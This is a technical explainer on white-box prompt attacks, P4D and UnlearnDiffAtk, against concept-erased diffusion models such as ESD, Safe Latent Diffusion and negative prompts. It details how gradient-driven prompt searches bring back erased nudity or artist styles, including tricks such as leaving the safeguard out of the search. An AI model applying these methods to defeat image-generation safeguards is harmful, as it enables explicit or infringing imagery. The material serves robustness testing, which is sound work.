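# White-box prompt attacks on concept-erased diffusion models: P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and their successors

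## Concept erasure and how a diffusion model uses a prompt

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image diffusion model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a kind of object or a category of unsafe picture. These models turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a written prompt. Their developers train them on huge collections of images from the web, so the models can imitate living artists and produce explicit content.

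A developer can also filter the training images and train again, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this training took 150,000 GPU-hours and that the new model still produced nudity. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Filtering the finished images takes far less compute, but anyone who has downloaded the model can switch the filter off. Most erasure methods instead make a small edit to the weights, so that the developer can publish the edited version. The generator after erasure is the *erased model*, and the original, which still produces the concept, is the *unerased model*.

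In 2023 two groups began using gradients computed through an erased model's own weights to search for prompts that make it produce the erased concept. Chin, Jiang and colleagues presented P4D in *Prompting4Debugging* (2024), and Zhang, Jia and colleagues presented UnlearnDiffAtk in *To Generate or Not?* (2023). Another method, RECORD, followed in 2025. All three depend on how a diffusion model takes in and uses a prompt.

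### The denoising loss

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model behind most of this research, is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation, since training the strongest diffusion models directly on pixels could take 150 to 1,000 GPU-days. An encoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent z, and a decoder turns latents back into images. The diffusion process runs entirely on latents.

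Training starts by spoiling a latent. The training program draws random Gaussian noise ε and a timestep t, which says how much of the noise to add, and mixes the two:

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, until hardly anything of the image remains. The *denoiser*, a network with weights θ, receives the noisy latent z_t, the timestep t and a prompt c, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training minimises the average squared error of that estimate over many images, noise samples and timesteps:

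L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise over tens or hundreds of steps, and then decodes the result.

After training, the loss can also serve as a rough measure of how well a prompt fits a picture, and UnlearnDiffAtk relies on this. If the denoiser has learned to link Van Gogh's name to his style, a prompt naming him should on average give a smaller error on a noisy latent of his painting than a prompt naming Rembrandt.

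### From prompt to denoiser

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table maps each token to a vector, its *token embedding*. The text encoder turns the sequence of embeddings into a new sequence of vectors, in which the vector for "Gogh" also reflects the "Van" before it. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser, but Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained one, CLIP, and keeps its weights fixed.

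These vectors enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Write τ(c) for the text encoder's output and φ(z_t) for the denoiser's internal representation of the noisy latent. Each cross-attention layer computes

Q = W_Q φ(z_t),  K = W_K τ(c),  V = W_V τ(c)

and outputs softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, where d is the length of the vectors under comparison. Every location in the latent thus has a query (a row of Q), and every token has a key and a value. The softmax turns the match between a query and the keys into weights that sum to one, and the location receives that weighted mixture of values. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt has no other way in.

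Everything after the table lookup is differentiable, so one can compute how a small change to each token embedding would affect any loss on the denoiser's output. The lookup is not differentiable, because tokens are discrete and none lies between two rows of the table. The network will accept any vectors of the right size as embeddings, including ones that match no row.

### Classifier-free guidance

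In practice the program that generates images does not use the denoiser's prediction for the prompt as it stands. It exaggerates the prompt's effect, with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for models that take a class label. During training they replaced the label, at random, with a null token ∅. One network thereby learned to predict noise both with and without a condition, and doing this for 10 or 20 percent of the training examples gave better results than doing it for half. For a text model the condition is the prompt, and ∅ is an empty prompt. At each generation step the program runs the denoiser twice and combines the results:

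ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

The guidance scale s, normally above 1, multiplies the bracket, which contains what the prompt adds to the prediction. (Ho and Salimans use a weight w instead, where s = 1 + w.) Larger values of s make individual pictures sharper and more typical of the condition, but also make the pictures more alike.

By Bayes' rule, if the two predictions were exact, the bracketed difference between them would be proportional to the gradient of log p(c | z_t), the log-probability that a noisy latent belongs to condition c. The denoiser would then contain a classifier that nobody had trained separately. Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's predictions are only estimates, and that their difference is in general not the gradient of any classifier. The difference still works well enough to steer generation toward a condition or away from it.

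### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues ran guidance backwards and trained the result into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, is a target in both the P4D and the UnlearnDiffAtk experiments, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) still includes it among its baselines. It needs no images, only a short text naming the concept. The aim is a new distribution over images,

P_new(x) ∝ P_orig(x) / P_orig(c | x)^η

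which makes an image less likely the more clearly the unerased model would classify it as c. The exponent η sets the strength. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule and replacing the gradients with noise predictions gives a target for the denoiser:

ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ← ε_orig(z_t, t, ∅) − η [ε_orig(z_t, t, c) − ε_orig(z_t, t, ∅)]

This is the guidance formula with s set to −η. Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one under edit. For each step, the edited copy runs partway through generating an image from the prompt "Van Gogh", which yields a half-denoised latent. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the prompt and without it, and the two predictions together give the target. The edited copy then takes one gradient step towards the target under a squared-error loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out as

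L_ESD = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε_orig(z_t, t, ∅) − η [ε_orig(z_t, t, c) − ε_orig(z_t, t, ∅)])‖²

A thousand such steps, one latent at a time, complete the erasure.

A toy calculation with single numbers in place of arrays shows the effect. Suppose the unerased model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". Guidance at s = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, a strong push towards the style. With η = 1, ESD trains the edited model to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "Van Gogh". If its prediction without a prompt is still 0.2, the same guidance now gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, so the prompt pushes the image away from Van Gogh's style about as strongly as it previously pushed towards it.

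Erasure works well for the words in the training prompt. In a study with 13 participants, people saw five real works by a modern artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, imitations from the unerased model 3.21, and images from the model after ESD 1.12.

But the loss contains only one prompt, c. It has no term for a prompt that describes thick, swirling brushwork without the name, or for a meaningless string of tokens that happens to affect the denoiser similarly. Training changes the model's response to such inputs only to the extent that the response depends on the updated weights.

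Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions of ESD, which fine-tune different weights. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, which they call a gateway to the prompt, and ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers of the denoiser. In their tests on pictures of a car, cross-attention contributed to the car's features when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another, contributed whether or not the word was there. Accordingly, ESD-x removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles nearly untouched. ESD-u has a broader effect and also removes some of the same look from other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for things that appear without being mentioned in the prompt.

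In the original paper's own measurements, the broader version, ESD-u, also impaired the model's ability to generate objects that were not targeted. Across ten object classes, it cut the rate at which a classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on average, but recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasure was weak for churches, where recognition fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 percent and the model tended to remove the crosses but keep the building. Raising η strengthens erasure but also does more damage to unrelated concepts. When the target was explicit content, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases erased from 83 to 92 percent, while the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects grew from 7 to 34 percent.

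The description above covers models that predict noise. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, where the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of how that model schedules its noise. This now seems too strong as a claim about the idea behind ESD, since *FlowErase-OPD* describes an adapted ESD loss that applies negative guidance to velocity predictions.

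### Three places to intervene

Methods that alter the **denoiser**, such as ESD, form the largest family of erasure methods. Another is Concept Ablation (Kumari, 2023, *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*), which takes about five minutes per concept. UCE, one of the methods compared in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), calculates new cross-attention weights with a closed-form formula, without a training loop.

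A second family fine-tunes the **text encoder** and leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser receives different vectors for the same words. The main example is AdvUnlearn, which builds on ESD and has been tried on both parts of the model. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses the text-encoder version. Someone who holds the weights could undo the erasure by restoring the original text encoder, which can't be done through prompts alone.

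The remaining methods leave the weights unchanged and act through **guidance at generation**. A negative prompt puts the unwanted words where the guidance formula has ∅, so every step moves away from them. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a separate safety term to the guidance. Chin and colleagues attack both alongside ESD, and for convenience the literature often treats a model guided this way as another erased model, although the concept is still fully present in the weights. In the user study, with artists' names as the target, Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the average rating to 2.00 and negative prompts lowered it to 2.22, so both were weaker than ESD. Anyone running the model on their own computer can also leave out the extra term.

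### What the attacks test

Gandikota and colleagues claim in their abstract that their weight-editing method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but in the body of the paper they say only that it "cannot be easily circumvented". Their evidence came from ordinary prompts, which either named the concept or came from an existing collection of risky prompts. The attacks are a harder test because they check whether any other input still makes the erased model produce the concept.

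*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) took pictures of an erased concept and optimised a new word embedding until the erased model reproduced what they showed. Adding that embedding to the prompt brought back erased styles, including in ESD-x models. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) suggests that ESD-x breaks the mapping from text to picture but leaves the visual knowledge in the convolutional layers intact. The paper's evidence for this is mixed. Fine-tuning erased models on unrelated images brought back golf balls in both ESD-x and ESD-u models, but it brought back Van Gogh's style only in ESD-u models. This may be because rebuilding a precise link between a name and a style takes more training than the models received.

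An optimised embedding of this kind is a *soft prompt*, made of freely chosen vectors that need not correspond to any text. Using one requires software that accepts vectors as input. A *hard prompt* consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a person can type it. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both search for hard prompts. P4D matches the erased model's noise predictions to the unerased model's, while UnlearnDiffAtk scores prompts by how well they account for a *target image*, a picture that contains the erased concept.

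Both searches need *white-box access*, meaning the attacker has the erased model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Papers usually measure these attacks by their *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test prompts for which a detector finds the erased concept under attack, though some count generated images instead. The *pre-attack rate* is the same share with the original prompts. If a Van Gogh detector fires for 5 of 50 prompts before the attack and for 30 of 50 during it, the pre-attack rate is 10 percent and the ASR is 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues count prompts that needed no attack as successes, so their 60 percent would include the original 10.

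## Matching the erased model's noise predictions to the unerased model's

P4D is a tool for developers who want to test a safeguard before they release a model. Chin and colleagues assume that these developers have both the unerased and the erased model, and P4D uses both. It starts from an ordinary prompt P that brings out the concept in the unerased model but not in the erased one. It then searches for another prompt, P*, from which the erased model makes much the same picture as the unerased model makes from P.

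P4D compares the two models' noise predictions at one denoising step. Comparing their finished pictures would take far more computation, because each picture is made in 25 denoising steps in these experiments and the gradient would have to pass back through all of them.

### The objective

Suppose ESD has removed Van Gogh's style from a model, and P is "a harbour at night in the style of Van Gogh". (Chin and colleagues themselves tested cars, French horns and several kinds of unsafe content, but the procedure is the same.)

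1. The unerased model generates an image x from P.
2. The encoder compresses x into a latent z. The program picks a timestep t and adds the corresponding amount of noise, which gives z_t.
3. The unerased denoiser predicts the noise in z_t from the prompt P, and the erased denoiser predicts it from the current candidate P*.
4. The program measures the squared distance between the two predictions and changes P* to reduce it.

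The quantity to minimise is therefore

L(P*) = ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, P) − ε_θ′(z_t, t, P*)‖²

where θ stands for the unerased model's weights and θ′ for the erased model's. In the earlier toy example, the unerased model predicted 0.5 for "Van Gogh" and the model after ESD predicted −0.1. The original prompt thus has a loss of 0.6² = 0.36 on the erased model. A string of tokens for which the erased model predicts 0.4 has a loss of only 0.01, whether or not the string mentions a painter.

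The search changes neither network. For a given latent and timestep, the unerased model's prediction is a fixed target, so the program needs one forward pass through that model and no gradients. The gradient comes entirely from the erased model. Write e for the embeddings of the candidate prompt, r for the error ε_θ′(z_t, t, P*) − ε_θ(z_t, t, P), and J for the matrix of derivatives of the erased denoiser's output with respect to e. Then

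∇_e L = 2 Jᵀ r

Backpropagation computes this product without building J. It carries the error back through the erased denoiser's layers, into the keys and values of the cross-attention layers, and through the text encoder to the token embeddings. Because it passes through the weights that ESD edited, the gradient reflects how the erased model responds to words, which may differ a good deal from how the unerased model does.

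P4D maps the embeddings to real tokens during the search, so the result is a hard prompt. The P4D-N variant learns a new prompt, starting from random tokens, while P4D-K keeps the original prompt P and inserts learned tokens into it.

### Why equal predictions should give similar pictures

In the type of diffusion model that Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, describe, each generation step draws the next latent from a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is

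μ = (z_t − (β_t / σ_t) ε̂) / √(1 − β_t)

where ε̂ is the predicted noise, σ_t is the noise level as before, and β_t is the variance of the noise added between neighbouring timesteps. Everything in the formula except ε̂ is the same for both models if they start from the same latent. So if their predictions agree, the next latent has the same distribution, and with the same random draw it is the same latent. If the predictions agree there as well, the argument repeats, and at the end both models have produced the same picture.

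The predicted noise is also proportional to the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy latent. Two models whose predictions agreed everywhere would therefore define the same distribution over images. P4D requires only one prompt for which the erased model's predictions match those of the unerased model with P while denoising toward one kind of picture.

As a baseline, Chin and colleagues tried a simpler target, the noise that the program itself added to z. They adapted PEZ, a method that recovers a prompt from a picture. On ESD, this baseline found working prompts for 26.59 percent of the starting prompts, compared with 50.65 percent for P4D-N. Against negative prompts, it found them for 12.44 percent, compared with 25.44 percent for P4D-N. They attribute the difference to P4D's use of information from both models.

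The unerased model's prediction seems to be a better target than the added noise. The added noise is random, so predicting it exactly from z_t would require every detail of the image x. No short prompt supplies that, and even the unerased model predicts the noise with some error when given P. The unerased model's prediction contains only what a model that has learned the concept can infer from z_t and P, so a good prompt might enable the erased model to match it.

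*M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes P4D as a white-box attack that aligns noise predictions with the original model's, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes optimisation-based prompt attacks on erased models similarly. The second description does not fit UnlearnDiffAtk, which scores prompts against a target image. *FlowErase-OPD* uses P4D to test the robustness of flow-matching models, for which the natural equivalent of P4D's loss would compare velocities rather than noise predictions.

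### What a match at one timestep leaves open

The argument for similar pictures depends on the two models' noise predictions agreeing at every step, but each P4D update compares them on one noisy latent at one timestep. Chin and colleagues call the timestep "arbitrary" and use a batch size of one. If the program draws a new timestep for each update, the 3,000 updates will cover the range of timesteps on average, but a low loss on any single update is weak evidence about the finished picture.

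Some timesteps matter much more than others. When t is small, most of the picture is still visible in z_t, and a denoiser can estimate the noise with little help from the prompt. The two models' predictions may then match almost regardless of P*. Koulischer and colleagues cite research showing that generation settles on one kind of picture over another during brief periods. A match outside those periods might not affect whether the concept appears. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (2024), which recovers prompts from pictures, restricts its search to a selected range of timesteps and compares this with using all of them.

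The latents are another problem because P4D makes z_t by adding noise to x, a finished picture that already contains the concept. In normal use, the erased model starts from pure noise and has to reach such a latent through its own predictions. A small error in an early step leads to a slightly different latent, which the search may never have included, and errors can build up over 25 steps.

Then there is classifier-free guidance, which magnifies the mismatch. The objective, as Chin and colleagues write it, compares predictions made with a prompt, whereas generation combines these with predictions made without one. Write c and u for the unerased model's predictions with and without a prompt, and c′ and u′ for the erased model's. After guidance at scale s, the two models differ by

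s (c − c′) − (s − 1)(u − u′)

In the toy example, the candidate prompt's prediction of 0.4 is 0.1 below its target of 0.5. With u′ unchanged at 0.2, a guidance scale of 7.5 increases this error to 0.75, since the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.7 instead of 2.45. If the erasure had also changed the prediction without a prompt, the guided prediction would miss its target even at a loss of zero. For example, with c′ = 0.5 and u′ = 0.25, it would be 2.125, which is 0.325 too low.

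### The image check

P4D compensates by testing prompts with full guided generation. After every 50 updates, it uses the erased model to generate an image x* from the current hard prompt and measures the cosine similarity between x* and x. If the similarity is the highest so far, it stores the prompt. After 3,000 updates it returns the stored prompt, which need not be the last one or the one with the lowest loss.

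A full search includes 60 such checks. Each check takes 25 steps, with two runs of the denoiser per step for guidance, so together they take about 3,000 forward passes, as many as the updates require from the erased denoiser. Checking after every update would have taken fifty times as many passes.

Similarity to x is only a proxy for the presence of the concept. An erased model could reproduce the harbour, boats and night sky without the brushwork and still score fairly well. Chin and colleagues also set no minimum similarity, so the search always returns a prompt, and they then use a separate detector to check whether the concept has reappeared.

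On the nudity prompts for ESD, the average similarity between x and x* was 0.73 with P4D-N and 0.40 with random prompts. Inserting random tokens into the original prompt, without optimisation, already gave 0.67, so any prompt that keeps the original words gets much of the resemblance without a search. P4D-N's figure is more impressive because it starts from random tokens, although a search that selects for similarity should score well on this measure.

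The search uses one fixed random seed per prompt, so it might also find prompts that work only with that starting noise. Chin and colleagues tried each successful prompt with ten new seeds. For P4D-N, an average of 7.4 of the ten seeds brought the concept back in ESD, and 9.6 did in the SLD-MAX setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. These prompts evidently do not depend on the original noise alone, though the averages exclude prompts that had failed on the original seed.

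### Searching with the safeguard switched off

A search on a model edited with ESD always includes the erasure. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) act only through guidance, so the search can run with or without them. Chin and colleagues tried both and tested the resulting prompts with the safeguard on in each case.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, have the denoiser make three predictions at each step: one for the user's prompt P, one for the empty prompt ∅, and one for a text S that lists unwanted content. Leaving z_t and t out of the notation, the combined prediction is

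ε̃ = ε(∅) + s [ε(P) − ε(∅) − γ],  γ = μ [ε(S) − ε(∅)]

The factor μ is set separately for each element of the latent. It is zero unless ε(P) − ε(S) falls below a threshold, and its size is clipped to avoid spoiling the picture. An ordinary negative prompt, as Koulischer and colleagues note, pushes with a constant scale even when the picture is unrelated to the unwanted concept. SLD also waits for a warm-up period before it intervenes and carries some momentum from one step to the next. A loss on one noisy latent can't build up that momentum because it has no earlier steps.

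When the safeguard is on during the search, the program applies this guidance to the erased model's prediction before calculating the loss. When it is off, the program skips the guidance and never gives the denoiser the safety text. The percentages below are the shares of nudity starting prompts for which P4D found a prompt that got past the active safeguard. SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG are SLD's two strongest presets.

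| Safeguard | P4D-N, on in search | P4D-N, off in search | P4D-K, on in search | P4D-K, off in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-MAX | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD-STRONG | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompts | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

All six comparisons favour leaving the safeguard out, but the gains vary widely. Against SLD-MAX, which had 204 starting prompts, P4D-N's gain was about 31 prompts, while P4D-K's gain of 0.42 points was less than one prompt. Against negative prompts, with 209 starting prompts, P4D-K gained more than P4D-N, at about 25 prompts compared with five.

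Chin and colleagues call the effect "information obfuscation". They hypothesize that the safeguard restricts the search to part of the embedding space, so the search misses prompts that would have worked.

P4D's results on SLD are odd, however. SLD leaves the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 unchanged, so with the safeguard off, the two networks in P4D's objective are identical and the original prompt P has a loss of exactly zero. Yet SLD blocks P, since Chin and colleagues chose starting prompts that it blocks. The user's prompt enters the SLD formula only through ε(P), so a prompt P* that matched P's predictions perfectly would give the same guided predictions and the same blocked picture. The prompts that got through must therefore have matched P imperfectly. They presumably conveyed the concept in a somewhat different way that SLD's fixed safety text suppressed less.

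One baseline is consistent with this. Random tokens inserted into P, again without optimisation, got past SLD-MAX for 22.94 percent of prompts. The argument might also explain why P4D-K gained so little on SLD-MAX. P4D-K keeps P in the prompt, so with the safeguard off, the loss is lowest when the inserted tokens have no effect. P4D-K's twelve-point gain against negative prompts fits less well, although those tests used a different model, Stable Diffusion 2.0.

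### The comparison with obfuscated gradients

Chin and colleagues compare their finding with a well-known problem in image classification. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences against adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Many defences seemed to withstand gradient-based attacks only because they made the gradient useless. Some contained operations with no proper derivative, some randomised the input or the network, and others ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on such effects. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

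One warning sign of this problem listed by Athalye and colleagues is that attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it. More information about the target should never hurt an attacker, so when it does, the search is probably failing and the defence may not be strong. Similarly, in P4D, a search that ignored the safeguard beat one that took it into account.

It is less clear whether the cause is the same. SLD's threshold and clipping could plausibly damage the gradient, since a small change to the prompt usually doesn't alter which elements fall below the threshold. A negative prompt involves no threshold or clipping. It adds a term that doesn't depend on the candidate prompt, which shifts the target for the candidate's prediction but leaves the calculation differentiable. Yet P4D-K gained most against negative prompts. "Information obfuscation" is probably best understood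 as a name for the observed effect, whose mechanism is still unknown.

The remedies also differ. Athalye and colleagues kept the defence in the forward pass, so that the loss still measured the complete system, and replaced the troublesome part with a smooth approximation only when calculating gradients. When they used the approximation in both passes, the attack was useless or many times weaker. P4D, however, does better without the safeguard in either pass. An attack that kept SLD in the forward pass and approximated only its threshold in the backward pass might do better still, but the P4D experiment didn't include that setting.

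The negligible gain for P4D-K on SLD-MAX does not rule out that SLD-MAX hides something from that search. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this kind of inference for classifiers, because the usual warning signs of gradient obfuscation do not cover every case and their absence does not rule it out.

Chin and colleagues left the safeguard out of the search by default in later experiments on SLD and negative prompts, which is why their paper gives two different rates for the same attack on the same safeguard. Their published code has a switch for this setting.

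Whether the safeguard is on or off during the search can change what a developer concludes about a fix. Chin and colleagues tested a simple defence by adding each prompt P4D had already found to the negative prompt for the same starting prompt, then running P4D again. With the safeguard on during the search, P4D-K's success rate fell by about half, from 20.36 to 10.05 percent. With it off, the rate fell only from 32.46 to 23.44 percent. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that about 10 percent of prompts were still vulnerable, but the second search found working prompts for more than twice as many.

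## Using the erased model as its own classifier

UnlearnDiffAtk does not use the unerased model in its search. It starts from a target image, such as a Van Gogh painting, and looks for a prompt that helps the erased model predict the noise in a noisy copy of that image. Zhang and colleagues derived this loss from research on diffusion models as image classifiers, but their derivation includes an unnecessary approximation and uses very little of the classifier once that step is removed.

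### From denoising errors to class probabilities

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, turned text-to-image models into classifiers without training them further. Given an image x and a list of prompts c_1, c_2 and so on, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x belongs to prompt c_i:

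p(c_i | x) = p(c_i) p(x | c_i) / Σ_j p(c_j) p(x | c_j)

If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the factors p(c_i) and p(c_j) cancel. The likelihood p(x | c) is the difficult part, because computing it would require an integral over every path by which the model could have arrived at x. A diffusion model does supply a lower bound on its logarithm, however, and up to a constant this bound is roughly the negative of the denoising loss. Write D(c) for this loss on the single image x under prompt c, averaged over timesteps and noise samples. Li and colleagues put −D(c) in place of log p(x | c), which gives

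p(c_i | x) ≈ exp(−D(c_i)) / Σ_j exp(−D(c_j))

Suppose the errors on a painting are 0.2 for "Van Gogh", 0.5 for "Rembrandt" and 0.4 for "Monet". The exponentials of the negative errors are 0.819, 0.607 and 0.670. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 39, 29 and 32 percent, so the classifier labels the painting "Van Gogh".

These are probabilities only in a loose sense, because D(c) stands in for a bound, and the exact bound would also weight the timesteps unequally. Li and colleagues tested the unequal weights on a model that takes class labels. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the exact bound gave 71.6 percent accuracy and the plain average 77.5 percent. Bayes' rule motivates the score, but the reason to use it is its accuracy in practice. Stable Diffusion 2.0, with no labelled examples, classified 61.4 percent of ImageNet test pictures correctly,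 compared with 58.2 percent for a small version of CLIP and 76.8 percent for a much stronger one. Clark and Jaini obtained results comparable to CLIP's with Google's Imagen and with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Estimating D(c) takes many samples, because the error depends far more on the particular noise than on the prompt. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a Great Pyrenees dog. The errors under "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" varied wildly from one noise sample to the next, but the difference between them was much steadier. Only differences matter to the classifier, as a rearrangement of the formula makes plain:

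p(c_i | x) ≈ 1 / Σ_j exp(D(c_i) − D(c_j))

Both papers therefore test every prompt on the same noisy latents. Clark and Jaini found that, with Imagen, this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100. Even so, Li and colleagues' method took about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture, because it has to try so many classes. To speed this up, they suggested backpropagating through the diffusion model to find the condition c that maximises log p(x | c). If c may be any prompt and the model is an erased one, this is UnlearnDiffAtk's objective.

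### From classification to an attack

Erasure changes the model's errors, and so changes how it classifies images. In the earlier toy example, ESD moved the prediction for "Van Gogh" from 0.5 to −0.1 and left the prediction without a prompt at 0.2. If the true noise is 0.6, the error for "Van Gogh" rises from 0.01 to 0.49, while the error for the empty prompt stays at 0.16. The erased model therefore no longer classifies the painting as a Van Gogh. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for another prompt that gives the erased model a low error on the painting.

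Write x_tgt for the target image and c′ for the candidate prompt, which has the role of P* in P4D. From here on, D(c) is the erased model's error on x_tgt. Zhang and colleagues begin with the problem

maximise over c′: p_θ′(c′ | x_tgt)

By the rearranged formula, this is equivalent to

minimise over c′: Σ_j exp(D(c′) − D(c_j))

This sum is awkward. It needs an error for every competing prompt c_j, and it isn't obvious which prompts should compete. Zhang and colleagues remove the competitors with Jensen's inequality for convex functions, which in this case says that for any numbers a and b,

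exp(a − b) ≤ ½ exp(2a) + ½ exp(−2b)

With a = D(c′) and b = D(c_j), the second term on the right doesn't contain c′, so they drop it. The first term increases with D(c′), so they drop the exponential as well. What is left is UnlearnDiffAtk's objective:

minimise over c′: E ‖ε − ε_θ′(z_t, t, c′)‖²

The inequality is the weak step. A prompt that minimises an upper bound need not minimise the quantity it bounds, unless the two are close. The gap here is ½(exp(a) − exp(−b))², which is zero only if a = −b. Since neither error can be negative, this requires both to be zero. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the left side is 0.74 and the right side is 0.93.

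Zhang and colleagues reply that the bound is tight if there are only two classes, such as "Van Gogh" and "not Van Gogh". Their appendix instead proves the more useful result that, with two classes, the prompt with the smallest error is also the most probable one. The proof doesn't need the inequality, because the sum is 1 + exp(D(c′) − D(c_2)), which increases with D(c′).

### The competing prompts drop out

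The restriction to two classes is unnecessary too. Zhang and colleagues do not give the following argument, which extends their appendix to any number of competitors. Let a be the error under the candidate c′, and let b_j be the error under the j-th competing prompt. The candidate is itself one of the labels, and its own term in the sum is exp(a − a) = 1. The sum is therefore

1 + Σ_j exp(a − b_j) = 1 + e^a Σ_j e^(−b_j)

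If the competitors are fixed, Σ_j e^(−b_j) is a positive constant, so the sum increases with a. Minimising a therefore gives the same best prompt as maximising the probability, regardless of which competitors one picks or how many.

If the competitors are "Rembrandt" and "Monet" from the example above, with errors of 0.5 and 0.4, a candidate with an error of 0.2 has a probability of 39 percent, and one with an error of 0.3 has 37 percent. Adding a third competitor with an error of 0.1 lowers these probabilities to 27 and 25 percent, but the first candidate is still ahead. If p is the candidate's probability and a is its error, the gradient of −log p with respect to the prompt is (1 − p) times the gradient of a, so the two gradients have the same direction and differ only in length.

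The argument needs a uniform prior over prompts, which assigns a string of unrelated word fragments the same probability as a sentence. With a prior that favours ordinary language, the search would maximise log p(c′) − D(c′) and give up some accuracy for readable text.

Without the competitors, the objective is the model's original training loss, with the weights fixed and the prompt free to change. Textual Inversion, a 2022 technique that learns a new word embedding from a few pictures of something, uses the same loss. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RECORD, describes the soft-prompt attack in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* as a direct application of Textual Inversion. UnlearnDiffAtk also minimises this loss but allows only real tokens. The search doesn't classify anything, but the classifier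 interpretation gives a reason why a low error might indicate the right concept.

The loss therefore also cannot single out the erased concept. Tokens that describe the boats in a painted harbour can lower the error, and so can tokens that convey the brushwork. Adding "a photograph of a harbour" as a competing prompt would not help, because its error is another constant. The contrast would have to come from a second picture. If the program subtracted the candidate's error on a photograph of the same harbour, tokens that only describe boats would gain little, because they would lower both errors.

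This may matter more for styles than for objects. Clark and Jaini tested pictures in which an object had the shape of one class and the texture of another, and both of their diffusion models were very good at classifying them by shape. A painter's style is largely texture, so it might have a fairly small effect on the denoising error. UnlearnDiffAtk is partly protected against this problem because it keeps the original prompt and puts three to five new tokens in front of it. The prompt already mentions the harbour, so the new tokens reduce the error most by supplying whatever the erased model fails to take from the rest of the prompt.

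### True noise or the unerased model's prediction

The losses of P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk now differ only in the target for the erased model's prediction. P4D uses the unerased model's prediction as the target, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses the true noise ε.

The two losses can rank prompts in opposite orders. Suppose the true noise is (1.0, −0.5) and the unerased model predicts (0.9, −0.4).

| Candidate prompt | Erased model's prediction | Loss against true noise | Loss against unerased model |
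|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, −0.5) | 0 | 0.02 |
| B | (0.9, −0.4) | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.72 | 0.50 |

UnlearnDiffAtk's loss is lowest for A and P4D's is lowest for B, but both are much higher for C. The targets in the example are about 0.14 apart, so by the triangle inequality, the square roots of a candidate's two losses can differ by at most that much. More generally, when the targets are close together, the choice of loss can reverse the order of two candidates with similar errors, but both losses will be high for a prompt that is far from either target.

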